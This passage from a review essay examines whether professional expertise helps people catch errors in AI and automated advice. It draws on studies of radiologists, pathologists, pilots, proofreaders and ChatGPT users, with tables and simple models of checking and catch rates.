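The trainees' deference led them to recommend unnecessary follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the 30 false findings, up from 9 without the AI, while the other groups' recommendations hardly changed. But it also had a large benefit, because with the AI the trainees found every real aneurysm.

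One result in the study does dip at the middle level of expertise. Without the AI, the trainees correctly cleared 81% of healthy patients, the qualified radiologists 70% and the neuroradiologists 88%. The qualified radiologists were readier than the trainees to call something an aneurysm, which gave them more false positives but also helped them find 97% of the real aneurysms, against the trainees' 69%. The dip alone therefore doesn't show that some training makes people worse. With the AI, it disappeared, and the three groups cleared 66%, 79% and 94% of healthy patients.

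Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, had far more participants and four levels of experience. They showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Participants decided whether each eardrum was healthy, had fluid behind it or showed an acute infection. They then judged the same photographs again with advice from an invented AI, which was wrong about three of them. On those three photographs, accuracy was as follows:

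| Clinical experience | Unaided | With wrong AI advice | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

Accuracy under wrong advice rose with each step up in expertise, but the drop caused by wrong advice did not shrink in the same way. Every group lost between 15 and 20 percentage points, and the most experienced doctors lost the most. They still scored highest because they knew more about eardrums to begin with. They also lost a smaller share of their correct answers than the students did, about a third compared with half.

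The aneurysm study suggests that experience makes people harder to sway, while the eardrum study suggests that it mainly makes them better at the task. Neither is conclusive, since one had nine readers and the other had three photographs with wrong advice. The difference may not matter much to someone choosing an overseer, because the more experienced people caught more errors in both studies. However, in one large study, discussed in the next section, experience predicted nothing.

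### Confidence and the cost of resisting

An overseer can avoid bad advice by ignoring all advice, so it is important to know whether experienced people are selective. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far advice moved people. They asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the AI's and *F* the final one, then

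$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

Someone who first estimates 20%, sees the AI suggest 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. The average was 0.51, so the AI's estimates counted for about as much as the pathologists' own.

Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, which ran from under five years to over 15. The most experienced people relied on the AI about 0.18 less than the least experienced, other things being equal. Reliance also fell by 0.03 with each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale. Both results fit the idea that experts hold on to their own judgments. But reliance rose by 0.08 with each extra point of confidence in the AI-assisted estimate. People who had followed the AI tended to feel surer of the result, which makes confidence a poor warning sign.

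However, the measure does not distinguish good advice from bad, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced people may rely too little on an accurate system. They also fitted a straight line to the experience scale, which could hide a curved relationship, and only two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, looked at good and bad advice separately. They recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers (the staff who take X-rays). Each participant examined X-rays of arms and hands and said whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that the AI had focused on, followed by its verdict. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

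When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the qualified radiographers' fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, the students gained 13.0 points and the qualified radiographers 14.7. The qualified radiographers reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's verdict 19.3% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the students. They seem to have resisted bad advice selectively rather than being stubborn about all advice.

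The evidence is weak, though. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant, and many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones. The study compared only two groups, so it cannot show what happens in between. Each group was also mixed, with students ranging from first-years to people about to qualify, and qualified radiographers ranging from new recruits to people with more than 20 years' experience.

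Experts are not always so selective. *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) studied doctors examining Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. When the AI's suggestion was correct, experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and less likely to switch from a wrong answer to a right one.

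Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found a more extreme contrast among 21 clinicians who used medical notes to judge whether children had autism. When the AI was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 66.7%. When the AI was right, trainees did better, at 68.8% against 56.3%. But the percentages imply that trainees made only four decisions with wrong AI advice and fully trained clinicians six, so the 0% could easily be due to chance.

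### How low the scale goes

Most of the "inexperienced" people in these studies were doctors. The least experienced group in the mammogram study had been practising for nearly three years on average, and the medical students in the eardrum study had finished their course on ear, nose and throat medicine. They would all be somewhere in the middle of a scale that included the general public. If trust in AI peaks among people with a little training and then declines, studies like these might show only the decline. The radiography study included 23 first-year students, who were probably closer to true novices, but did not report their results separately.

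The mammogram study is relevant to Sanchez's idea that the doctors most at risk are those who have stopped asking for help but do not yet know the answers. The radiologists with about five years' experience seem likely to be at this stage, and they did slightly better than the newer ones.

Sanchez's reasoning might still hold on a hospital ward, where a new doctor can ask a senior colleague, but in the experiment the only adviser was the AI. A habit of asking for help protects new doctors when the help is good, but it may have made them easier to mislead when the AI was wrong.

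### Do crowd workers simply have less reason to check?

Ziadeh and Knoche compared experts with people from outside the field altogether. Among the experiments in their review, nine found automation bias and four did not. All four that found none had tested domain experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Five of those that did find it had used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and had given them problems such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three more tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. (With two other studies of experts on unrealistic tasks, this makes ten rather than nine, so the counts are approximate.)

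Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the difference comes from motivation rather than expertise. Crowd workers work for money, so they want to finish quickly, and they have no stake in whether a stranger reoffends. The two studies of experts on unrealistic tasks support this suspicion. Both gave people with medical training work unlike their own, such as labelling medical articles by topic, and both found automation bias. This result might also mean that expertise helps only with the task a person has learned. Another difference is that most of the studies that found bias asked for predictions, which tend to be harder than judgments about the present.

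Motivation plausibly explains crowd workers' errors. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers missed more errors when objecting took extra typing. But motivation explains differences within a profession much less convincingly. Everyone in the aneurysm study was a radiologist doing the same exercise, and none were paid for accuracy. The trainees seem to have tried hardest, yet the AI misled them most. With the AI, they spent an average of 164 seconds on each scan, compared with 126 for the middle group and 118 for the neuroradiologists.

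All three groups read faster with the AI. The neuroradiologists cut their reading time by 23% and were no more likely to accept its false alarms. They needed less time, presumably because they knew what a harmless spot looked like.

Higher stakes would not necessarily make experts better at rejecting false alarms. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up anything the AI flagged, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because ignoring it could have legal consequences. In a real hospital, a neuroradiologist might recognise a false alarm and order an extra scan anyway.

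## The view that expertise protects little and can backfire

In most of the medical studies, experienced people followed bad advice less often than beginners did, but they still followed a lot of it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, tend to emphasize these remaining errors. Much of their evidence comes from pilots, who are highly trained and have strong reasons to get things right. They argue that knowledge does little good if experts stop using it because a machine is there. Some studies even suggest that skilled people lose the most.

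### Pilots and the limits of attention

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In the test scenarios, the automation sometimes failed to announce events and sometimes gave wrong instructions, so pilots could err by missing the events or following the instructions. Holding some pilots more accountable for their performance than others had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information and less likely to make errors.

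The researchers noticed that last pattern only after the experiment, and careful people may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check. Still, it suggests that the pilots differed more in whether they checked than in whether they knew how to. The pilots were also prone to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Expert knowledge may contribute to this, since someone who knows what normally accompanies a warning can fill in the rest without looking.

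*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that both novices and experts are prone to automation bias and to complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. According to the review, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

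Parasuraman and Manzey explain both problems in terms of attention. People become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A manual task goes wrong straight away if they neglect it, but neglecting a reliable automated task usually has no consequences, so they have little reason to keep watching it. When the automation does fail, they may be looking elsewhere, or looking at the right instrument without taking in what it shows.

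The students in Skitka's experiment were in this position. Throughout each simulated flight, they used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their own aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Students with the automated aid responded correctly to 83 of the 88 events that it handled properly, compared with 72 for students without it, but they missed far more of the events it failed to announce. They seem to have watched the aid instead of the gauges. However, they were no better at following the target, as they should have been if the aid had freed much of their attention.

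In terms of the earlier model, expertise mainly raises *d*, the chance that a check reveals an error, while competing tasks lower *c*, the chance of checking. A pilot who could diagnose any fault from the instruments will still miss one if he isn't looking at them.

This evidence doesn't show that experts are as easily misled as novices. Mosier and colleagues tested only pilots, so their experiment can't show whether students would have done worse. A bias can also affect both groups unequally. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong advice hurt every group but hurt the most experienced radiologists least.

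The attention account may also explain why the medical studies are more favorable to experts. Most of them had people review one image at a time with nothing else to do. A radiologist working through a long list while answering the phone is in a situation more like the pilots' and might be less likely to check the AI's output.

### Who gains from AI among 140 radiologists

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied which radiologists benefit from AI. They had 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and estimate the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as a broken rib or fluid around the lungs. Each radiologist assessed 60 patients. Most saw an AI's probabilities for half of those patients, and 33 assessed all 60 both with and without the AI.

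A radiologist's error is the distance between their probability and the correct one, and the benefit of AI is how much that error shrinks:

$$\text{benefit} = \text{error without AI} - \text{error with AI}$$

With AI, some radiologists improved by as much as 1.4 points and others got worse by as much as 1.3. Typical errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. After adjustment for measurement noise, the half who benefited most improved by an average of 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by an average of 0.36.

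Yu and colleagues tested whether three characteristics predicted how much a radiologist would benefit from AI help: having more than six years' experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools before. None made a significant difference, alone or in combination. When they combined all three, the radiologists they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and those they expected to gain less improved by 0.09.

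Skill did not predict the benefit either. The researchers measured each radiologist's unaided error on one set of patients and the benefit of AI on another. If they had used the same patients for both, radiologists who by chance read unusually badly without AI would have seemed to gain from it even if it didn't help them. Weaker radiologists did appear to benefit more when the researchers used the same patients, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate ones.

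They had fitted a straight line, though, and their results for five bands of unaided error look more like a hump:

| Error without AI | Average benefit | 95% confidence interval | Average error with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (most skilled) | −0.25 | −0.70 to 0.21 | 8.0 |
| Second lowest | −0.21 | −0.43 to 0.02 | 8.6 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.29 to 0.88 | 10.2 |
| Second highest | 0.30 | −0.49 to 1.09 | 12.0 |
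| Highest (least skilled) | −0.42 | −2.18 to 1.13 | 14.9 |

Only the middle band clearly benefited. The estimates for the least skilled are too imprecise to show whether they did worse than the middle band, and Yu and colleagues did not test for a curve. But there is no sign here that AI is worst for people of middling skill.

The AI's accuracy mattered much more than anything about the radiologists. Their error shrank by an average of 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the correct one, but grew by almost 17 when it was more than 80 points off. Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Overestimates did more harm than underestimates of the same size, although the researchers warn against inferring from this how the radiologists were thinking.

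### Why benefit is not a catch rate

The study measured overall benefit, which includes how much people gain when the AI is right, so it does not show whether experience helps people catch AI errors. A radiologist who ignores the AI gets no benefit from it, but she catches every AI error that she would have avoided by herself. One who follows the AI's good advice and is sometimes misled by its bad advice could also end up with a benefit of about zero.

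Serious AI errors were also too rare to affect the average much. The AI was off by more than 80 points in 371 assessments and within 20 points in about 176,000. If one radiologist were immune to the very large errors and another suffered the typical 17-point harm from each, their overall benefits would differ by less than 0.04 points, far less than the spread between radiologists. Smaller errors were more common and would add to the difference, but a study that looked only at overall benefit could easily miss a real advantage in resisting bad advice.

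Radiologists can benefit equally from AI and still differ in accuracy. The last column of the table shows that those who were more accurate without AI were also more accurate with it, and this held for most of the 15 findings individually. The Swedish eardrum study by Hedman and colleagues showed a similar pattern. So skill may be a good guide to whose final judgment to trust, even if it helps little in deciding who should get an AI tool.

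### The best readers and the hardest cancers

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, report, more worryingly, that a tool made the best readers worse. They reanalysed a British trial of computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. In the trial, 50 professionals read 180 mammograms, once with the software's marks and once without, and decided which women to recall for further tests. Sixty of the women had cancer.

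The original researchers found that the software did not significantly change the share of cancers that readers recalled (sensitivity) or the share of healthy women they recalled. They also found no evidence that it affected more able readers differently from less able ones.

Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that the averages were hiding effects in opposite directions. They scored each reader's ability from the readings without the software:

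$$\text{ability} = \text{share of cancers recalled} - \text{share of healthy women recalled}$$

Readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, on a scale where 0 means recalling women at random and 1 means reading perfectly. The researchers measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software. They used regression to estimate how the chance of recalling a cancer, with and without the software, depended on the reader's ability and the cancer's difficulty.

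The software seemed to help in some regions of the resulting map and do harm in others. The researchers used the map to divide the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, then measured the software's effect in the raw data. It raised the 44 less able readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six most able readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points.

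The six readers had recalled 40% of the harder cancers without the software, so a loss of this size would leave them at about 26%, below the 29% that the other 44 readers recalled unaided. If the result is real, expertise does backfire, and the harm appears among the most skilled readers rather than the moderately skilled ones.

The large effect is doubtful, partly because it comes from only six people and 89 readings, and so amounts to about 13 extra missed cancers. The researchers, who describe their method as exploratory, also chose the dividing lines after seeing where the software appeared to help and harm. That makes a striking difference between the groups much easier to find. A convincing test would fix the dividing lines in advance and use new readers.

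They also identified the best readers from the same unaided readings that they then compared with the aided ones. Some of the six may have been lucky in the unaided session, and would have done worse the next time with or without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues do not think this explains their result, because ability was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers that readers recalled. But the correlation narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.08), and a test with 50 readers could easily fail to detect a modest relationship.

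Over-reliance on the software may not explain these results. If readers had relied on it too much, they should have missed the cancers that it failed to mark, which were mostly the harder ones. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. Yet the regression's largest estimated drop in detection, from 71% to 28%, was for a cancer that the software had marked correctly and a reader as able as the best in the trial. When the researchers compared groups of readers directly, they found no significant effect for correctly marked cancers or for the others. The regression's estimates at the extremes of its range may reflect chance variation.

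The reanalysis also included only women with cancer. The most able readers may also have recalled fewer healthy women when they had the software. If so, they might have raised their threshold for recall without becoming worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

### When the software marks nothing

Some of the same researchers had already found better evidence that this kind of software can lead professionals astray. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, put together 60 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. It had marked the wrong place on 11 of them and nothing at all on the other nine. Twenty professionals read the mammograms with the software's marks, and 19 others read them without. They recalled the following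 shares of the cancers:

| What the software did | Readers with software | Readers without |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

The gap was widest on mammograms where the software marked nothing. Even after the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the mammograms, readers with the software recalled only 33% of the unmarked cancers, while readers without it recalled 54%.

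The researchers did not assign the software at random. They added the second group only after seeing how badly the first had done. The first group may have been weaker readers or more cautious about recalling anyone. It also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, and 10% of healthy women compared with 14% in the second group, although neither difference was statistically significant. On the other hand, 12 of its 20 members were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 in the second group. If radiologists are generally better readers, the comparison understates the harm.

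Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took a lack of marks as reassurance. This made some sense, because the software usually put about two marks on each case, and in the earlier trial only about 15% of the mammograms it left blank showed cancer. In the new set, a third of the blank ones did. The readers had all taken part in the earlier trial, and nobody told them that the software would do worse this time. Only ten of them answered a questionnaire afterwards, but four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five said its marks had been more useful.

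The experiment shows that trained professionals can miss cancers when software gives no warning. It did not compare readers at different levels of skill, so it does not support the claim that the most skilled readers are hurt most.

### Strong writers and the spell-checker

A small experiment on proofreading supports that claim more directly. According to CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness*, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh asked 33 undergraduates to correct a one-page business letter, half of them with Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker and half without. They divided the students by their verbal scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. The average numbers of errors were:

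| | Without checker | With checker | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher verbal scores | 5 | 16 | 11 |
| Lower verbal scores | 12.3 | 17 | 4.7 |

One sentence praised a candidate named Bales, who "has proven himself in similar rolls". The checker treated "Bales" as a plural and suggested changing "has" to "have", but did not flag "rolls", which should have been "roles". A student who trusted the checker would have introduced a grammatical error and left the spelling error in place.

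Galletta, Durcikova and colleagues (2005), in *Does spell-checking software need a warning label?*, published a fuller version with 65 students, 32 of them postgraduates. It separates three situations, with five examples of each in the letter. (The letter therefore had only 15 test items, so the averages of 16 and 17 in the news report probably come from an earlier version or a different way of counting.)

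Where the checker correctly flagged an error, it helped both groups, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones. Where it flagged something that was already right, both groups spoiled more of the text than students without it, and stronger verbal skills did not protect against this. Among students working without the checker, the stronger ones found many more of the errors that it missed than the weaker ones did. Stronger students who used it left about twice as many of these errors uncorrected and did no better than the weaker students.

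The researchers had expected the opposite, that weaker students would trust the checker more and stronger ones would know when to overrule it. This makes it less likely that they found the pattern because they were looking for it.

But the experiment was small, with about eight students in each group according to the news report and 16 according to the published version. The checker was also unhelpful on ten of the 15 test items, a harsh test of a tool that people mostly use for ordinary typing mistakes. Students had some reason to try, because the researchers had promised them credit based on their performance, but little depended on the letter itself.

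Calling the stronger students experts is also a stretch. Dennis Galletta told CBS News that "the experts performed just like the novices", but the published version counted any undergraduate with a verbal score above 570 out of 800 as an expert. A professional copy editor might have kept looking for errors the checker had missed. On a scale from poor spellers to copy editors, the stronger students would probably fall in the middle, and their misplaced trust in the checker would fit Horowitz and Kahn's theory about as well as it fits this one.

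### Having more to lose

A tool can cost skilled people more even if they trust it no more than anyone else does. Suppose that without a tool, a novice and an expert both check every line of a document. The novice finds 20% of the errors and the expert 80%. They then get a tool that correctly flags half of the errors, and both accept its flags but check only half as much of the remaining text. Each person's share of errors found is now

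$$\text{errors found} = m + (1 - m) \times c \times d$$

where *m* is the share that the tool flags, and *c* and *d* mean the same as before but apply only to the errors it leaves unflagged. The results are:

| | All errors, without tool | All errors, with tool | Errors the tool missed, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| Expert | 80% | 70% | 40% |

The tool makes the novice much better and the expert somewhat worse, although both have become equally lazy. The novice had little to lose by searching less, because the search was not finding much. The expert gives up a good search for a mediocre tool. (This assumes that the tool never flags anything wrongly. False flags would make both of them worse.)

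Even so, the expert catches more errors than the novice, both overall and among those the tool missed, which are the ones an overseer is there to catch. When both cut their checking by the same proportion, the expert still catches four times as many of the missed errors. The expert would fall to the novice's level only by checking just one unflagged line in eight while the novice checked half of them.

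Most of the evidence fits this reply. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the best radiologists were still the best with AI, and in the one by Galletta and colleagues, the stronger students still did better overall. In the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues, the neuroradiologists followed none of the AI's false alarms.

The errors that the spell-checker missed are the clearest exception. On these, the stronger students lost their whole advantage, so they must have cut back their searching more than the weaker students did. Perhaps a clean page looks more convincing to someone who is used to producing clean pages. Or the stronger students may have seen sooner that the checker was usually right about spelling, and assumed it was just as good at everything else.

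## Which expertise matters: the subject, AI in general or the particular system

The three views conflict less than they seem to, because researchers sorted people by different kinds of expertise. Horowitz and Kahn's hump appeared when they ranked people by how much they knew about AI. The steady gains came mostly from doctors ranked by years of practice. People who know a little about AI could be the most trusting even if radiologists become harder to mislead with each year of medical practice. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey also suggests that the kind of expertise matters. Respondents with a middling AI background switched their answers most often, but those who had done well during practice switched less than those who had done badly.

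Other studies suggest that skill at the task makes people harder for AI to sway. In the radiography study by Rainey and colleagues, qualified staff trusted AI less than students did, but they were probably also older, which might explain the difference. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases. The more senior residents' odds of showing automation bias were about one-eleventh of the juniors', though 20 people are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

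The same resistance can lead to mistakes when the AI is right. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was right, the two groups made about the same number of mistakes when they saw no AI suggestions. With suggestions, the tutors made more mistakes than the crowd workers in three versions of the display, but the difference disappeared when the AI explained its reasoning in text alone. The tutors weren't noticeably worse at the task, so they were probably less willing to take good advice.

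### The overconfidence puzzle

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the hump to overconfidence among people who have learned a little and think they know a lot. But if people follow whichever they trust more, themselves or the machine, as Lee and Moray found, overconfidence should make them follow the machine less. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and a beginner 50% of the time. If the beginner thinks she is right 80% of the time, she will keep her own answers and do worse. She will rely on the AI too much only if she rates it even higher than herself, at 95%, say. Sanchez and Dunning's zombie experiments showed that beginners overrate themselves, but this supports Horowitz and Kahn's explanation only if beginners also overrate the AI.

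He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, looked at what people who overrate themselves do with AI advice. They gave 249 crowd workers logic questions with four possible answers. Participants answered each question, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. After six questions, they guessed how many of their final answers were right. The AI was right on four of the six. The researchers then compared people who had guessed too low, correctly and too high:

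| | Guessed too low | Guessed correctly | Guessed too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overrated themselves turned down a lot of good advice, and would have scored higher by copying the AI every time. This is the under-reliance that the puzzle predicts. But they were also the worst at keeping right answers when the AI was wrong, and mere stubbornness should have made them better at that. (On this measure, the difference between them and the people who guessed correctly was not statistically significant.)

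The way He and colleagues formed the groups may explain both results. They compared each person's guess at their own score with a final score that already reflected how the person had handled the AI's advice. Suppose two people both guess that they got four right. One accepts a piece of good advice, gets four, and counts as accurate. The other rejects it, gets three, and counts as overestimating. Someone who gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one also loses a point. People who reject good advice or accept bad advice are therefore more likely to be classed as overestimators. Asking people to rate themselves before they saw any advice would have avoided the problem.

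The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they reported trusting the AI, so people who overrate themselves don't seem to trust it unusually much or unusually little. But reported trust can be a poor guide to behavior. He and colleagues also describe an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which people who thought they knew the task well reported more trust in an automated assistant but relied on it less.

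### Taking credit for the AI's answers

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Aalto University in Finland, found something closer to the inflated view of AI that the theory depends on. Its 246 participants in the United States solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT beside them on the screen, and had to consult it at least once for each problem.

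Beforehand, participants expected on average to get 11.6 problems right alone and 16.0 with the AI's help, and they expected the AI to get 16.5 by itself. With its help they got 13.0, about three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI. Afterwards they guessed, on average, that they had got 16.5, although nobody had got more than 16.

More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, which suggests that many submitted much the same ChatGPT answers. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most people rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and often just pasted in the problem and accepted the result. When people who work this way overestimate their own performance, they are largely overestimating the AI's.

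Participants who rated their AI literacy more highly were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the university's article that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". A second experiment with 452 people replicated the findings, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*.

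Results from the literacy scale are weak evidence that knowing about AI makes people overconfident. The scale asked people to rate themselves on 31 items, and someone who overrates their knowledge will probably overrate their test score too. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' self-rated AI skills predicted neither how they used a language model in a science task nor how well they did. Horowitz and Kahn's index has some of the same weakness, but they also gave people a short quiz, and the quiz scores showed a hump too.

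The Aalto finding also supports only the rising half of the hump. Overconfidence rose with AI literacy, but the study does not report that it fell again among the most literate. A sample of ordinary internet users might contain too few specialists to show a fall. The study also did not measure what share of the AI's mistakes people caught, and a person can misjudge a total score by four points and still notice some of those mistakes.

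Using AI doesn't always make people overestimate their own ability. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a later six-question test. On average, those who had used AI with no added feedback or rewards underestimated their scores by 0.5 questions, and those who had not used AI underestimated theirs by 0.9. The differences between the experiment's five groups were not significant. Predicting a future score is different from judging work already done with an AI, and people may distinguish between the two better than the Aalto results suggest.

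### Where the confidence comes from

After weighing the studies by He and Fernandes together, Koch (2026) argues in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that AI separates four things that usually go together: the quality of the work, the person's understanding of it, how good they think they are, and how accurate that opinion is. AI improves the work much faster than it improves understanding, and people judge their own ability by the work. Koch rejects the popular idea that AI simply makes the Dunning-Kruger effect stronger.

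On this account, which would resolve the puzzle, the source of a person's confidence matters more than the amount. In He's experiment, people worked out an answer first, so their confidence came at least partly from their own reasoning and gave them a reason to reject the AI's answer. In the Aalto study, ChatGPT supplied a fluent answer immediately, and people could feel more confident in both themselves and the AI.

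Koch cites some evidence for this. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers, those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities evaluated its output more actively. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* also reports that students who used ChatGPT freely grew more confident even when some of its advice was wrong. Asking students to reflect made them accept bad advice less often.

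Koch offers a conceptual argument, not a pooled analysis, and acknowledges that the direct evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks. The argument explains how someone can be both overconfident and over-trusting, but not why trust should peak among people with a middling knowledge of AI. Trust would peak there only if the last part of learning about AI lowered people's opinion of it.

### Does teaching people about AI help?

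If people eventually trust AI less as they learn more about it, a good course should take them past the point where they trust it most. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

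Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the diagnoses and reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

The doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, so if the three without planted errors were unaffected, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

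The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of AI training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken it. They lost 14 points on average, but untrained doctors might have lost more, the same or less. A later trial of warnings also used only AI-trained physicians. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign some doctors to the course and others to no course, then give half of each group flawed advice.

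The study also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the help the first group got from good advice, not harm to the second group. A doctor who spotted every planted error and worked alone on those three cases might still have scored lower than one who had ChatGPT's help on all six.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) did include a comparison group. Some American adults learned about AI by playing the part of a language model in training, while others were given different material. The first group scored higher on AI literacy afterwards (55.2 against 51.4), but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The researchers suggest this was because both sets of material discussed AI's limits. So teaching people a little about AI need not make them trust it too much, if the teaching covers how AI fails.

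Whether this makes people better overseers may depend on how well they know the subject. In work by Chiang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, a short lesson on machine learning reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task but made no difference to those who were bad at it. This fits the earlier model, in which the catch rate is *c* × *d*. A lesson about AI can persuade people to check more often, which raises *c*, but it doesn't raise *d*, the chance that their checks reveal anything.

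### Learning a system by using it

Long use of a reliable system can make people worse at catching its errors. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The more reliable the system was, the more people trusted it and the worse they monitored it. Over three sessions, they also got worse at detecting a single automation failure. More demanding displays made monitoring harder. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to cover the same experiments, adds that performance on those displays kept getting worse as people gained experience.

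Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two feedback loops that could explain this decline. Each correct output builds trust and makes the next check seem less necessary, while each visible failure has the opposite, stronger effect.

They tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, which students could check against the system's readings before approving the repair. Half of the students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, it made a wrong one, and this many students followed it:

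| Correct diagnoses beforehand | Had not seen the aid fail | Had seen it fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. Students who saw the early failure took about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their trust in the aid, but they kept checking at a high rate. They looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the other students.

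How many correct diagnoses came in a row made no significant difference, which does not support the idea that people become complacent when a system is reliable. But so few students made errors that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also trained the students to verify diagnoses, and an alarm signalled when to do it. Bailey and Scerbo's participants had to notice a failure while flying the aircraft, so they had more opportunity to stop looking for one.

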